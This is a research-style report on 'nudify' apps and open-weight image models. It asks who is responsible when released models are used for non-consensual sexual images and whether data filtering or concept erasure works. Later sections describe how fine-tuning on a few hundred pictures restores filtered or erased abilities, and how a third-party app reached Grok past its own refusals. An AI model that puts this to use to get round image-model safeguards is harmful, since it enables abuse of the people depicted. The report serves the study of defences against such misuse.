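Their definition was broad too. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that some of the 135 could only put a person in a bikini or lingerie, and that the group did not specify how many could produce a full nude. Apple disputes part of the list, and its spokesperson said that some of the apps are mainstream editing tools that cannot nudify, in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). Apple has an interest in a shorter list, but the average of 41 million downloads per app suggests that general-purpose apps make up much of the total.

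It is uncertain whether Grok is one of them. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) links the $3.9 billion to apps "such as Grok", but it is a campaigner's opinion piece, not the researchers' own description. In April, the Tech Transparency Project explicitly excluded Grok because its app refused to undress the women in the test photos. The project's headline findings for October give only the combined total. Sherman also describes the $3.9 billion as Apple and Google's revenue, but it is the amount the apps took in, of which the stores keep a share.

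A month later, three US senators gave a much smaller figure. They cited researchers who had found apps marketed through Meta's advertisements as generators of non-consensual sexual images, and put the apps' revenue at over $100 million, according to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). Apps sold mainly for this purpose have probably earned closer to the low hundreds of millions of dollars than $3.9 billion, though the lower figure would also miss payments made outside the app stores.

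An app's marketing does not reliably show what it can do. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like harmless tools and revealed a deepfake interface only after installation. Daffalla and colleagues collected 420 face-swap apps, found 155 that let a user put any face on any body, and tested each of those with an AI-generated face and a nude picture. About 70% of the 155 had no technical safeguard. None of the 420 described itself as a nudify app, so a count based on advertising would have missed the more than 100 that could be used as one.

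### Which models run inside the apps

The link between commercial apps and open-weight models is mostly inferred. In the Tech Transparency Project's April tests, the app whose model was identified most firmly used a closed one, xAI's Grok. When researchers asked the app to show a woman topless, it displayed a notice that xAI might process the photo, then produced the picture. The developer, in Tokyo, confirmed that the app used Grok and said he had not known Grok could generate such extreme content. Grok's own app refused similar requests in the same tests, so xAI's safeguards evidently depended on how a customer reached the model.

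In the invented case, the app's operator downloaded a fine-tune of Alder's open model. Many real operators probably do the same. Most large closed services try to block nudity, and a business that depends on nude images has good reason to want a model that nobody else can restrict or switch off. Open models can produce such images, and thousands of sexual fine-tunes are free to download. Kamachee and colleagues accordingly describe the open ecosystem as having enabled dozens of nudify apps. This evidence linking the apps to open models is indirect. San Francisco's lawyers alleged such a link in their complaint, but even they were not sure which programs the sites ran.

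An app's technique doesn't identify its base model either. Undressing features typically use inpainting, which is available in Stable Diffusion but also in Adobe's closed Photoshop, as "generative fill". Many of the apps in these counts only swap faces. The user supplies the nude picture, so the software never has to draw a body, and early face-swap programs worked without a diffusion model. Eric Zeng, one of the auditors of the face-swap apps, said in Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* that the developers of the underlying models had not designed them to avoid this use. His criticism doesn't establish that those models were Stable Diffusion, Flux or any other general-purpose release.

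A company's name in an app can also mislead people about which model generates the images. One developer told the Tech Transparency Project that it was adding an OpenAI tool, but that tool screens users' requests and doesn't generate images. An operator's servers, source code or invoices would be better evidence, and a court can order a company to hand them over. Even that evidence would only show which model the app used at one time, because an operator can replace the model without customers noticing.

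## On what grounds could the original releaser be held responsible?

Outsiders can rarely tell which model produced a particular fake nude, so the moral case against releasers concerns the decision to publish a model and the misuse likely to follow, rather than any one picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person had some influence on the outcome, could consider the consequences, and acted freely. Companies normally publish weights by choice, so the dispute is mostly about influence and foresight.

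### The argument in four premises

Applied to Alder, the invented company whose model ended up in a nudify app, the argument runs as follows:

1. Alder could foresee that people would use its model to make sexual images of real people without their consent.
2. Alder could have reduced this misuse of its model at reasonable cost.
3. Doing so would have reduced the harm overall, because not everyone would have switched to another model.
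4. Alder gained from the release.

The conclusion is that Alder shares responsibility for the harm it could have prevented. The argument also relies on the moral principle that people who can foresee serious harm to others and reduce it without an unreasonable burden should do so, even when someone else would inflict the harm.

Premises 3 and 4 are empirical. Premise 2 is partly empirical, because researchers can measure how much money a safeguard costs or how much it reduces picture quality, but not how much a company ought to give up to protect strangers. Premise 1 is empirical if it concerns what Alder's staff actually expected, but critics usually also mean what the staff should have expected. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas calls it negligent not to think about plausible side effects of one's work, and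 reckless to recognize them and do nothing. On this view, a releaser can be blamed even if it never considered the possible harms.

Foreseeability is easy to establish for recent image models. Reddit users were making fake nudes of famous women in 2017, and OpenAI was filtering sexual images and blocking celebrity names four months before Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. It was harder to predict then how easily people could target private individuals, because DreamBooth reached users only that autumn, but any company releasing a capable image model today can be expected to foresee both kinds of abuse.

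The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safeguards for open-weight models in general as immature, but describes filtering the training data as more promising than suppressing an ability afterwards. Premise 3 is the most contested because unsafe models are already public.

Premise 4 has little documentation. Kamachee and colleagues write that developers have commercial incentives to release models quickly, but they give no figures for what any company earned from an open release. Profit also came up in the dispute after an Italian court convicted three Google executives over a YouTube video of students assaulting a disabled person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the verdict said that Google could not realistically approve every upload, while others thought it immoral to exempt the company from liability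 for damage caused by a profitable business. An appeal court later acquitted the executives. Profit makes it fairer to ask a releaser to pay for safeguards or compensation, but someone who earns nothing can be just as careless. Premise 4 therefore has more bearing on how much a releaser owes than on whether it did anything wrong.

### How developers of a face-swap tool saw their responsibility

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people, all men, involved in an open-source deepfake project, including leaders, a moderator and users. The project publicly opposed non-consensual pornography and banned sexual material from its forums. The researchers chose it because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so they were probably more conscientious than most people who publish such software.

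Many of the project's participants thought they could do little about misuse because of "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. One leader regretted this lack of control, although he had helped choose the licence that gave up that control. The leaders had discussed adding a filter against pornography but concluded that users would delete it from the source code. They also feared that a filter would drive people to a copy of the project run by someone with no ethical rules. Several participants thought the technology would spread whatever they did. One said that blaming the project for deepfakes would be like blaming a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.

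The project's leaders acted on their objections to pornography by refusing technical help to anyone making it and banning people who asked, which they saw as their only real means of discouraging it. The project also responded to outside pressure. One leader said it published its ethical statements after Google removed it from search results and GitHub, which hosts its code, put it behind a login page. Another participant disagreed that a filter would be pointless, because he thought it would stop many people who wanted the finished video but had no interest in how the software worked.

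One project leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports sent by users' copies of the software. He needed the reports to fix bugs, so he tried not to read those details, and he acknowledged that someone could argue he should ban those users. The project had no general way to monitor its users, but it did receive some evidence of misuse, and he chose not to act on it.

Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by faulty software from harms caused by people using software that works as designed. Open source is good at exposing the first kind because anyone can inspect the code and see who wrote it. It helps little with the second because nobody can see what all the users are doing with the software.

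Fear of blame can also make developers less open. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), an interview study of people who document generative models, found that some were unwilling to write down appropriate uses for fear of being held accountable for misuse. One wanted a licence that freed the owner of responsibility for anything users did. Judging foreseeability only by what releasers put in writing would give them a reason to write less.

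### The case for the releaser

Daniel chose to humiliate Maya, and nobody at Alder did. Under versions of a principle found in both British and American law, when a second person freely and knowingly does harm, that act usually breaks the causal link to whoever made it possible. The principle deserves some respect because it treats Daniel as responsible for what he did, rather than treating his act as a predictable side effect of a software release. Without some such limit, carmakers would share the guilt whenever a criminal escaped by car.

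But Alder is accused of carelessness, which is a different wrong from Daniel's. Suppose someone feeding a neighbour's cat leaves the front door unlocked on a street with frequent burglaries. If a burglar walks in, the cat-sitter owes the neighbour something, despite not being the burglar. Legal theorists have struggled to explain why the cat-sitter should be excused if the damage comes from a predictable burglar, but not if it comes from a predictable storm through an open window. The carmaker is different because of premise 2: no reasonable change would make a car useless to robbers and still useful to everyone else.

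The comparison with paint has some merit. Most people who use an image model harm no one, and a toolmaker who tried to prevent every misuse would have to judge every user's purposes. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes even licence terms that forbid using software for torture. The foundation argues that such terms are unenforceable, and that people hold so many ethical positions, on meat or war for example, that nobody could practically comply with all of them.

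The comparison with paint is a good argument against using licences to police people's purposes, but it is less persuasive about what a model can do. Paint contains no separate ingredient for offensive pictures, whereas a model's ability to draw explicit nudity depends heavily on training pictures that the developer selected. The comparison is more convincing when the releaser has left out abilities the model could reasonably do without. But leaving them out also restricts some adults who use these models to make consensual sexual images or artistic nudes.

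Alder lost control of its model once it was published. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) notes that someone who releases only a model cannot store the requests people make or the images they generate. Alder therefore can't be blamed for failing to stop Daniel on the day he uploaded Maya's photo. But it did have control before publication, and it should have taken more care over the decision to release because it knew it could not reverse it. The objection that Alder lacked control does protect it from blame for misuse that depended on a later invention it could not have anticipated.

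Blaming the releaser may also give others an excuse. Daniel could say that the app made it too easy, the hub could say that Alder should have filtered its data, and politicians may find it simpler to criticize a few well-known companies than to pursue thousands of abusers. *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) discusses a set of principles, signed by more than 50 people from nine countries, that addresses this problem. Under these principles, the makers of a computing product are responsible for its foreseeable effects, and people who knowingly use it are responsible for their use. Shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game", so nobody's share shrinks simply because more people become involved. Daniel is fully responsible for what he did to Maya, regardless of how much Alder did wrong.

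The reply seems right as an account of blame, but it doesn't settle whom a regulator should pursue first. Investigators have limited time, and hours spent on model developers can't be spent finding people like Daniel.

### When many people contribute

Shared responsibility was a well-known problem in computing long before image generators. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, contributing to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. Maya's case differs because at least one contributor, Daniel, meant to do harm. The others are harder to judge because each can truthfully say that the picture also required other people's decisions.

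A long supply chain also changes what people feel responsible for. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often saw ethical questions about their systems as outside their own agency, ability or responsibility. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study attributes this partly to modular design. Engineers can use a component without knowing how it was made or where it will end up, so the knowledge needed to judge the whole system is scattered. One response is to give each party a duty that fits its position. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) takes this approach to research with potentially harmful uses, where researchers, funders and governments can each act at a different stage and none has full control.

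Someone must still carry out each duty in such a scheme. The nearly 200 nudify programs that Ding and Suresh describe run on open-source face-swap models, which independent programmers have developed since 2017 without company backing. The creators of the most popular model also built a website for fake pornography to encourage people to use their code. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST mentions these tools, but Ding and Suresh argue that its remedies mainly suit large corporate models. Blocking certain words in a written request, for example, does nothing when the user supplies only a photo. They think the guidance is wrongly based on the assumption that the technology is trustworthy and only its users are malicious.

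Ding and Suresh cite a count of 35,545 fake images of 26 members of the US Congress, but they don't break such images down by tool, so it is unclear what proportion comes from tools that no company released. These tools have creators, and some are more culpable than Alder because they wanted people to make such images. But contributors may be anonymous, and a project can continue under new leaders if the original ones leave. Rules for companies would not affect much of this activity. These older tools affect Alder's responsibility only through premise 3, because some people would have used them if Alder's model had been safer.

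### What researchers owe the person depicted

The older tools often produce pictures that viewers can recognize as fake, but the people shown still suffer. Fake intimate images violate their dignity whether or not anyone believes them. In *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) argue that technical research has overlooked this harm. Most of that research tries to protect viewers from deception by detecting or labelling synthetic pictures. A label on Maya's picture would tell her old colleagues that it is fake, but they would still have seen it. If Qiwei and colleagues are right, Alder cannot meet its obligations to her by adding a watermark.

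A review of 39 highly cited papers from 2020 to 2025 found that 34 did not mention intimate images, five mentioned them in passing, and none designed a defence specifically against them. This result is partly due to the search, which required words such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark". It could have missed work on removing sexual abilities from models, or on altering photos so that models cannot easily edit them. The sample is therefore good evidence of what deepfake-detection research neglects, but weaker evidence about the whole field. The review's suggestion that such images probably make up more than half of generative AI use is also too broad, since it relies on studies of Grok and deepfake videos.

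Qiwei and colleagues extend responsibility to the researchers whose methods others adapt. They point to an analysis of a large deepfake marketplace whose members shared software repositories that cited 43 academic papers. Leading conferences had published and celebrated face-swapping, inpainting and methods for teaching a model one person's appearance. They argue that the field that produced these techniques shares the duty to reduce the damage. They answer the objection that this is a job for lawmakers by arguing that laws take years while the techniques change within weeks.

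A whole field cannot easily act on a duty, which is again the problem of many contributors. But one of their recommendations is that individual researchers limit access to models that are especially good at inpainting or preserving a person's identity, for instance by sharing them only with other researchers.

### Four cases

Alder trained on web pictures that included pornography and removed none of it. The premises fit Alder well if filtering works and if some abusers would not have found a substitute. In November 2022, three months after the unfiltered original, Stability AI released a version of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered data, so filtering was evidently feasible for that company. Alder would bear a small part of the responsibility for a very large number of images. Its share of the responsibility for Maya's picture may be slight compared with Daniel's, but its decision affected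 many other people.

A company that removes sexual images before training its model can still foresee that someone will teach the model to draw nudity. But it has taken a reasonable step to prevent this, so the modifier who adds the ability carries more of the blame. How well the company filtered also matters, so a company that wants credit for its precautions should let outsiders check them. Wan became popular for sexual content despite Alibaba's filtering, but Alibaba published no details of its method and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked.

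A hobbyist makes an adapter of a local newsreader from photos she has posted online, and publishes it without asking her. The base model can already draw nudity. The hobbyist gains at most some attention, but the other premises can apply more strongly here than to either company. The likely victim is one identifiable woman, and preventing the harm requires only not posting the file. Withholding one more adapter of a film star might change little, but this may be the only one of the newsreader, so withholding it could make more difference. That difference is shrinking as editors that need only a single photo improve. Qiwei and colleagues argue that reproducing her likeness without consent injures her dignity even if nobody makes a nude image. It would be harder to prove what the adapter led to. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) finds that verifiable cases of modifiers causing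 concrete harm are surprisingly scarce, possibly because the causal link is hard to prove.

The last case is a university group that publishes the weights of a new photo editor and cannot monitor its use. This doesn't excuse the group any more than it excuses Alder, since large companies can't see what people do with downloaded weights either. The group's smaller budget is more relevant. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a model in stages, starting with a monitored service, can be harder for academics than for large firms. The group can therefore reasonably be expected to spend less on safeguards, and its gain from the release is mostly reputation. It still has to consider misuse. A research-paper checklist reproduced in *UniDG* (2026), which presents a generator of defect images, includes image generators among the models that may need safeguards on release. The suggested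 safeguards are usage rules, restricted access or safety filters, and the checklist calls for a good-faith effort rather than a perfect solution. A group that cannot afford to run a service could build its editor on a base model trained without sexual images, or publish the paper without the weights.

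## Does leaving sexual images out of the training data reduce later misuse?

A developer that removes sexual images before training can claim to have taken a reasonable precaution, but how much credit it deserves depends on what filtering achieves. Filtering makes a base model less able to generate nudity. The evidence that it reduces misuse after release is weaker, because one person can fine-tune the model to add the missing ability and share the result publicly.

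### How a filter decides what to remove

Billions of pictures are too many for people to check, so developers use a classifier, a model that scores how likely each picture is to be sexual. They discard every picture that scores above a threshold they choose. LAION built such a classifier for LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. The classifier gives scores from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023).

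Any threshold lets some sexual pictures through and catches some harmless ones, perhaps a photo of swimmers or a Renaissance painting. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, report that in a test the classifier caught 96.45% of sexual pictures and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe pictures in the whole dataset, because LAION flagged only about 3% of all pictures. That 3% is about 175 million of the 5.85 billion pictures. If all of these were sexual, and the classifier caught sexual pictures at the same rate as in the test, it missed more than 6 million others.

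A developer can miss fewer sexual images by lowering the classifier's threshold or combining several classifiers, but this also removes more harmless pictures. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), which describes the training of a faster version of Flux, used a threshold of 0.2 and still kept over 90% of one LAION collection. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, excludes any picture that at least one of three classifiers flagged.

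Classifiers can also do worse on AI-generated pictures, which some newer datasets contain in large numbers. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion's safety checker on sexual images. The checker scored 0.833 on pictures from LAION-5B and 0.727 on AI-generated ones, where the score is out of 1 and combines the share of sexual images it catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

### LAION-5B and the abuse images in it

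LAION assembled the dataset from a public archive of web pages, starting with about 50 billion images and keeping those whose captions matched the picture. It left the sexual images in and attached the classifier's scores to them, so that each user could decide what to exclude. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset only for academic research and warned against using it in deployed systems without careful study. They also cited Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had already released publicly, as evidence of the dataset's usefulness.

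LAION thus left the decision about sexual images to developers, but it made filtering easy by including the scores with the data. Stability AI did not use these scores to remove sexual images when it trained the first Stable Diffusion models.

LAION tried to remove illegal material before publishing the dataset, partly by comparing images with hashes of known CSAM, but missed some. After the Stanford researchers' discovery in December 2023, LAION worked with them, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection on a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how they compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and web addresses, so they did not have to open the images. They removed 2,236 links, fewer than one in two million. Hash matching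 finds only material that someone has already identified, so the cleaned version may still contain abuse images that no one has reported.

Removing every image of child sexual abuse from the training data would not be enough to stop a model from generating new ones. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. A developer that wants to prevent this by filtering its data has to remove at least one of those two kinds of image.

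### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 on Civitai

Stability AI used LAION's classifier to remove adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tunes of each Stable Diffusion generation on Civitai, including those of SDXL, a successor released in July 2023. SDXL's technical report doesn't say whether its training data contained sexual images.

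| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images in the training data | Included | Filtered | Not reported |
| Sexual fine-tunes | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of sexual to other fine-tunes | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other fine-tunes (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |

Kamachee and colleagues define the ratio in the fourth row as the number of sexual fine-tunes (second row) divided by the number of non-sexual ones (third row). Stable Diffusion 1.x had 199 times as many sexual fine-tunes as 2.x, but it also had about 81 times as many non-sexual ones, so its ratio was about 2.4 times as high (0.49 ÷ 0.20).

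Most of the gap therefore exists because few people adapted 2.x for any purpose. If 2.x had the same ratio as 1.x but remained as unpopular as it was, it would have had about 460 sexual fine-tunes instead of 186. If it had kept its own ratio but been as popular as 1.x, it would have had about 15,000. Kamachee and colleagues call the comparison a "notable empirical success story" for filtering, but acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may have contributed. The lower ratio is modest evidence that filtering discourages sexual use, but the 199-fold gap is strong evidence only if filtering also caused the low adoption.

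Filtering sexual images out of the training data probably explains some of Stable Diffusion 2.0's small following. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people abandoned version 2.0 because it could not generate sexual content. SDXL's much larger following fits this explanation if Stability AI trained it on unfiltered data. Kamachee and colleagues infer that it did, but largely from the rise in sexual use, so SDXL is not independent evidence that filtering matters.

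Other changes could have put people off 2.x. Creţu and colleagues note that it has a different text encoder and works at a higher resolution. Another Reddit user complained that 2.0 was poor at celebrities and artists as well as sexual content, and a nudity filter is unlikely to explain why a model is bad at imitating painters. By November 2022, people had also built tools and fine-tunes for 1.x that they would have had to remake for 2.x. Version 2.1 followed within weeks with a looser filter, but the count for 2.x is still tiny even with 2.1 included.

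If the filter did drive people away, the developer lost many users who had no interest in nudity, which is a serious drawback. Those who did want nudity could keep using 1.x, so the count for 2.x doesn't measure how much misuse the filter prevented overall.

### Video models whose developers report filtering

Alibaba's technical report for Wan 2.1, an early version of the video model that became popular for sexual content, says in one sentence that the developers scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered it. The report doesn't give the threshold or the amount removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter let too much through, or whether it worked and people who modified the model then taught it what was missing.

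Of the other nine video families that Kamachee and colleagues compared, only CogVideoX's developers said they had filtered sexual images, and they said so by email, without details. CogVideoX accounted for 8% of the non-sexual search results on Reddit and under 1% of the sexual ones, a record that looks much better than Wan's. Mochi 1, whose developers mention no filtering, also had a smaller share of the sexual results (0.2%) than of the non-sexual ones (4%). In this small group, whether a developer reports filtering is a poor guide to how people use its model, and developers who don't mention filtering may still have done it.

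A model's usefulness for other purposes may matter more. Modifiers had little reason to add nudity to Stable Diffusion 2.x, because 1.x could already generate it. Wan was also popular for ordinary video, which made adding nudity to it more worthwhile.

### What a filter changes inside the model

Released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training the same model repeatedly on about 8 million pictures and varying the share of unsafe ones. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to produce unsafe images. With no unsafe pictures in training, 16.6% of the results were unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%.

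Cutting the unsafe share of the training pictures from 9.6% to 5% made very little difference, while removing the last 1.2% lowered unsafe results by about four points. A developer that filters only partially can discard many pictures and gain almost nothing. The proportion of unsafe pictures also mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to more unsafe results among 1 million training pictures than among 8 million.

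"Unsafe" covers nine categories here, including weapons, violence and hate, so these percentages are not rates of nudity. Still, sexual content and nudity changed most consistently with the training data. Nudity made up 28% of the unsafe training pictures in the 1.2% version but accounted for 1.8 points of the four-point increase, whereas weapons made up 37.5% and accounted for only 0.8. A likely reason is that a model has to be trained on pictures of nude bodies to reproduce them, but can compose a threatening or humiliating scene from harmless parts.

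Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The overall share of unsafe results rose by about six percentage points a year, but the share containing nudity stayed flat. They think developers may be filtering sexual images while paying less attention to other unsafe images. If so, filtering is more common than developers report.

No filter brought the share of unsafe images close to zero. When Friedrich and colleagues discarded every training picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the generated images were still unsafe. This is partly due to the text encoder, which developers usually take ready-made from an earlier model. Replacing it with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the figure for the ordinary filtered model from 16.6% to 9.6%. On harmless requests, every version produced about 1% unsafe images,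 so people who aren't looking for such images would hardly notice the filter.

### How easily fine-tuning restores the content

Fine-tuning on harmless pictures can undo part of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each version on attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. The cleanest model's share of unsafe results rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest increase among the versions trained on about 8 million pictures. It remained safer than the version trained on the most unsafe pictures, but the gap shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that training on better pictures makes a model more capable and realistic in general, including on unsafe subjects.

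Creţu and colleagues studied people who fine-tune a model to restore what the developer removed. They chose to filter out children instead of sexual images, because "child" is easier to define than sexual conduct. Since generating CSAM for an experiment would be illegal, they tested whether the models could depict a child wearing glasses. The best of the more than 20 detection methods they compared found 94% of the children, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

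They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets and asked people to judge the results. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues looked for the smallest number of attempts that gave a 95% chance of at least one success. Even without fine-tuning, the filtered models needed only 12 on one dataset and 9 on the other. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per picture, so the task was harder with the filter but still not hard. After a short fine-tune on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered model needed just one more attempt than the unfiltered one on the first dataset, and no more on the second. The filter still had some effect, since the children the model drew looked about three years older.

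The filtered training data still contained images of children that the detector had missed. To test whether fine-tuning could undo even a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character from its name or from any of 20 descriptions. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

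They conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models". This is fair when someone is prepared to fine-tune the model or download someone else's fine-tune. It is too strong when someone has only the base model, because filtering did create a real if small obstacle in their own experiment. Their evidence also applies only indirectly to fake nudes of adults, since glasses are a simple addition to a face and nudity may be harder to learn or combine. They acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the stand-in and the real thing, which they could not lawfully test.

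The evidence that filtering is a lasting safeguard comes mainly from language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model made it more resistant to tampering, especially in combination with safeguards added after training. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. Someone restoring dangerous technical knowledge to a language model may have to supply many connected facts, while a few hundred pictures can teach an image model what something looks like. If so, the result for text is weak evidence about filtering nudity from image models. Kamachee and colleagues, who recommend filtering, agree that its effect on harmful fine-tuning of image models is not yet fully understood.

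If Alder had filtered sexual images out of its training data well, the hobbyist would have had to collect such images and train the model to produce nudity from scratch. That takes some effort, but once one person has done it and shared the resulting model, others can use it without repeating the work.

### What filtering costs

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of picture quality from filtering. The model trained on the fully filtered data scored 28.1 on FID, a measure of how far generated pictures as a group differ from real ones, and the model trained on the original data scored 27.9 (lower is better). The lead author works at Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux and would itself face any loss of quality from filtering, so the company's interests don't obviously favour this result.

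Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, found a clear loss of image quality. They argue that a model also learns about light, geometry and composition from pictures with unwanted subjects, and that the developer loses this by discarding them. In one experiment, their model's FID score, where lower is better, was 7.92 when trained on all the data and 10.72 when trained only on the safe part. But the experiment counted only dogs as safe, which excluded 869 of 1,000 categories, whereas Friedrich and colleagues removed about 1% of their pictures. The two results are compatible, and a nudity filter that removes a few per cent of the data is much closer to what Friedrich and colleagues tested.

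To avoid the loss, Sundara Rajan and colleagues train on all the data and direct the unwanted concepts into a separate branch of the model, which the developer then removes. The model's FID was 8.35 without the branch. This experiment used stand-ins such as animals and vehicles, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for nudity.

Neither experiment tested anatomy, where users would most expect a nudity filter to do damage. A model trained on few images of unclothed bodies may be worse at drawing shoulders, hips or a person lying down. FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it could easily miss a few badly drawn limbs. Creţu and colleagues found that overall quality scores mostly stayed the same after they removed images of children from the training data, but one filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds and more often drew women as if in a painting. A nudity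 filter could similarly affect images of swimmers, dancers or breastfeeding mothers without changing the overall score much.

The most thorough filter removes all images of people from the training data. OpenAI's researchers did this with an early model called GLIDE and, according to Creţu and colleagues, could not then get it to produce any images of people. Few users would want a general image model with that limitation.

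Filtering nudity also takes away lawful uses, including figure drawing, medical illustration and sexual images that adults make of themselves or of invented characters. But much of the web's pornography may have come from people who never agreed to its use in training, which weakens these users' claim to have models trained on it. Ding and colleagues report that researchers have found pornography, NCII or known CSAM in several general-purpose datasets, including LAION-5B. Filtering therefore benefits the people in the training pictures, whether or not it reduces later misuse.

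Adults who want a sexual image model could instead fine-tune the base model on pictures of performers who had agreed to this use, so a releaser could filter the base model's training data without ruling out consensual work. But anyone able to download that fine-tune could combine it with an adapter for Maya's face, and the performers' consent would not protect her.

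## Can a safeguard built into released weights survive fine-tuning?

A developer can also try to remove an unwanted ability from a finished model before releasing it. This changes the weights, so a downloader can't leave the safeguard out, as they can with a separate safety checker. But the downloader can still fine-tune the weights, which may restore the ability.

### What a safeguard has to withstand

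With enough images, computing power and time, someone who has downloaded a protected model can teach it almost anything, so a safeguard can only increase the resources that misuse requires. The increase is the amount needed to get the unwanted ability from the protected model, minus the amount needed to get it from the same model without protection.

Researchers usually count this cost in training steps, the small adjustments to the weights that follow each picture or batch of pictures.

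In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, 200 pictures were enough to teach a model a Pokémon character it had never seen. Even if a developer removed a concept completely, the model would only be like one trained on perfectly filtered data. To do better, a safeguard must make the model harder to teach than one that never knew the concept. Concept erasure is designed only to remove a concept, while a newer family of methods, called immunization, is designed to make relearning harder.

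Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write in *Erased but Recoverable* that researchers have mostly judged erasure by whether it suppresses the target and whether the model still draws everything else well. They propose a third criterion, "erasure persistence", meaning whether the suppression lasts when people fine-tune the model.

### How concept erasure works

*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, as the first erasure method for models that work from text. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. As *CRCE* (2025) explains, both copies receive the same noisy picture xₜ. The frozen copy estimates the noise twice, once with the name of the unwanted concept, c, and once with an empty description, ∅. The difference between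 the two estimates is the direction in which the name pushes the picture. ESD reverses it:

target = ε*(xₜ, ∅) − η · [ε*(xₜ, c) − ε*(xₜ, ∅)]

Here ε* is the frozen copy's estimate and η sets how far the target is moved away from the concept. Suppose that at one point in the picture the estimate is 0.30 with no description and 0.50 with the concept's name. The name adds 0.20, so the target is 0.10 with η = 1 and −0.30 with η = 3. Training reduces the squared difference between this target and the second copy's estimate when given the concept's name. Afterwards, a request for the concept steers the picture away from it.

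In its original form, ESD needs only a description of the concept, so the developer doesn't have to collect explicit images. The developer can change either the cross-attention layers, through which words influence the picture, or the other layers. Changing the other layers suits content that may appear without anyone asking for it. One alternative, unified concept editing (UCE), calculates new values for some of the weights directly, without any training.

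Erasure works fairly well on a model that nobody has fine-tuned. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts that tend to produce nudity, and 97% of the resulting pictures contained it. Three versions of the erasure method ESD reduced this to between 3.5% and 6.3%.

### Hiding a concept and removing it

A model that no longer draws dogs on request may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may still have the ability but no longer connect it to the word "dog". *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first "destruction-based removal" and the second "guidance-based avoidance".

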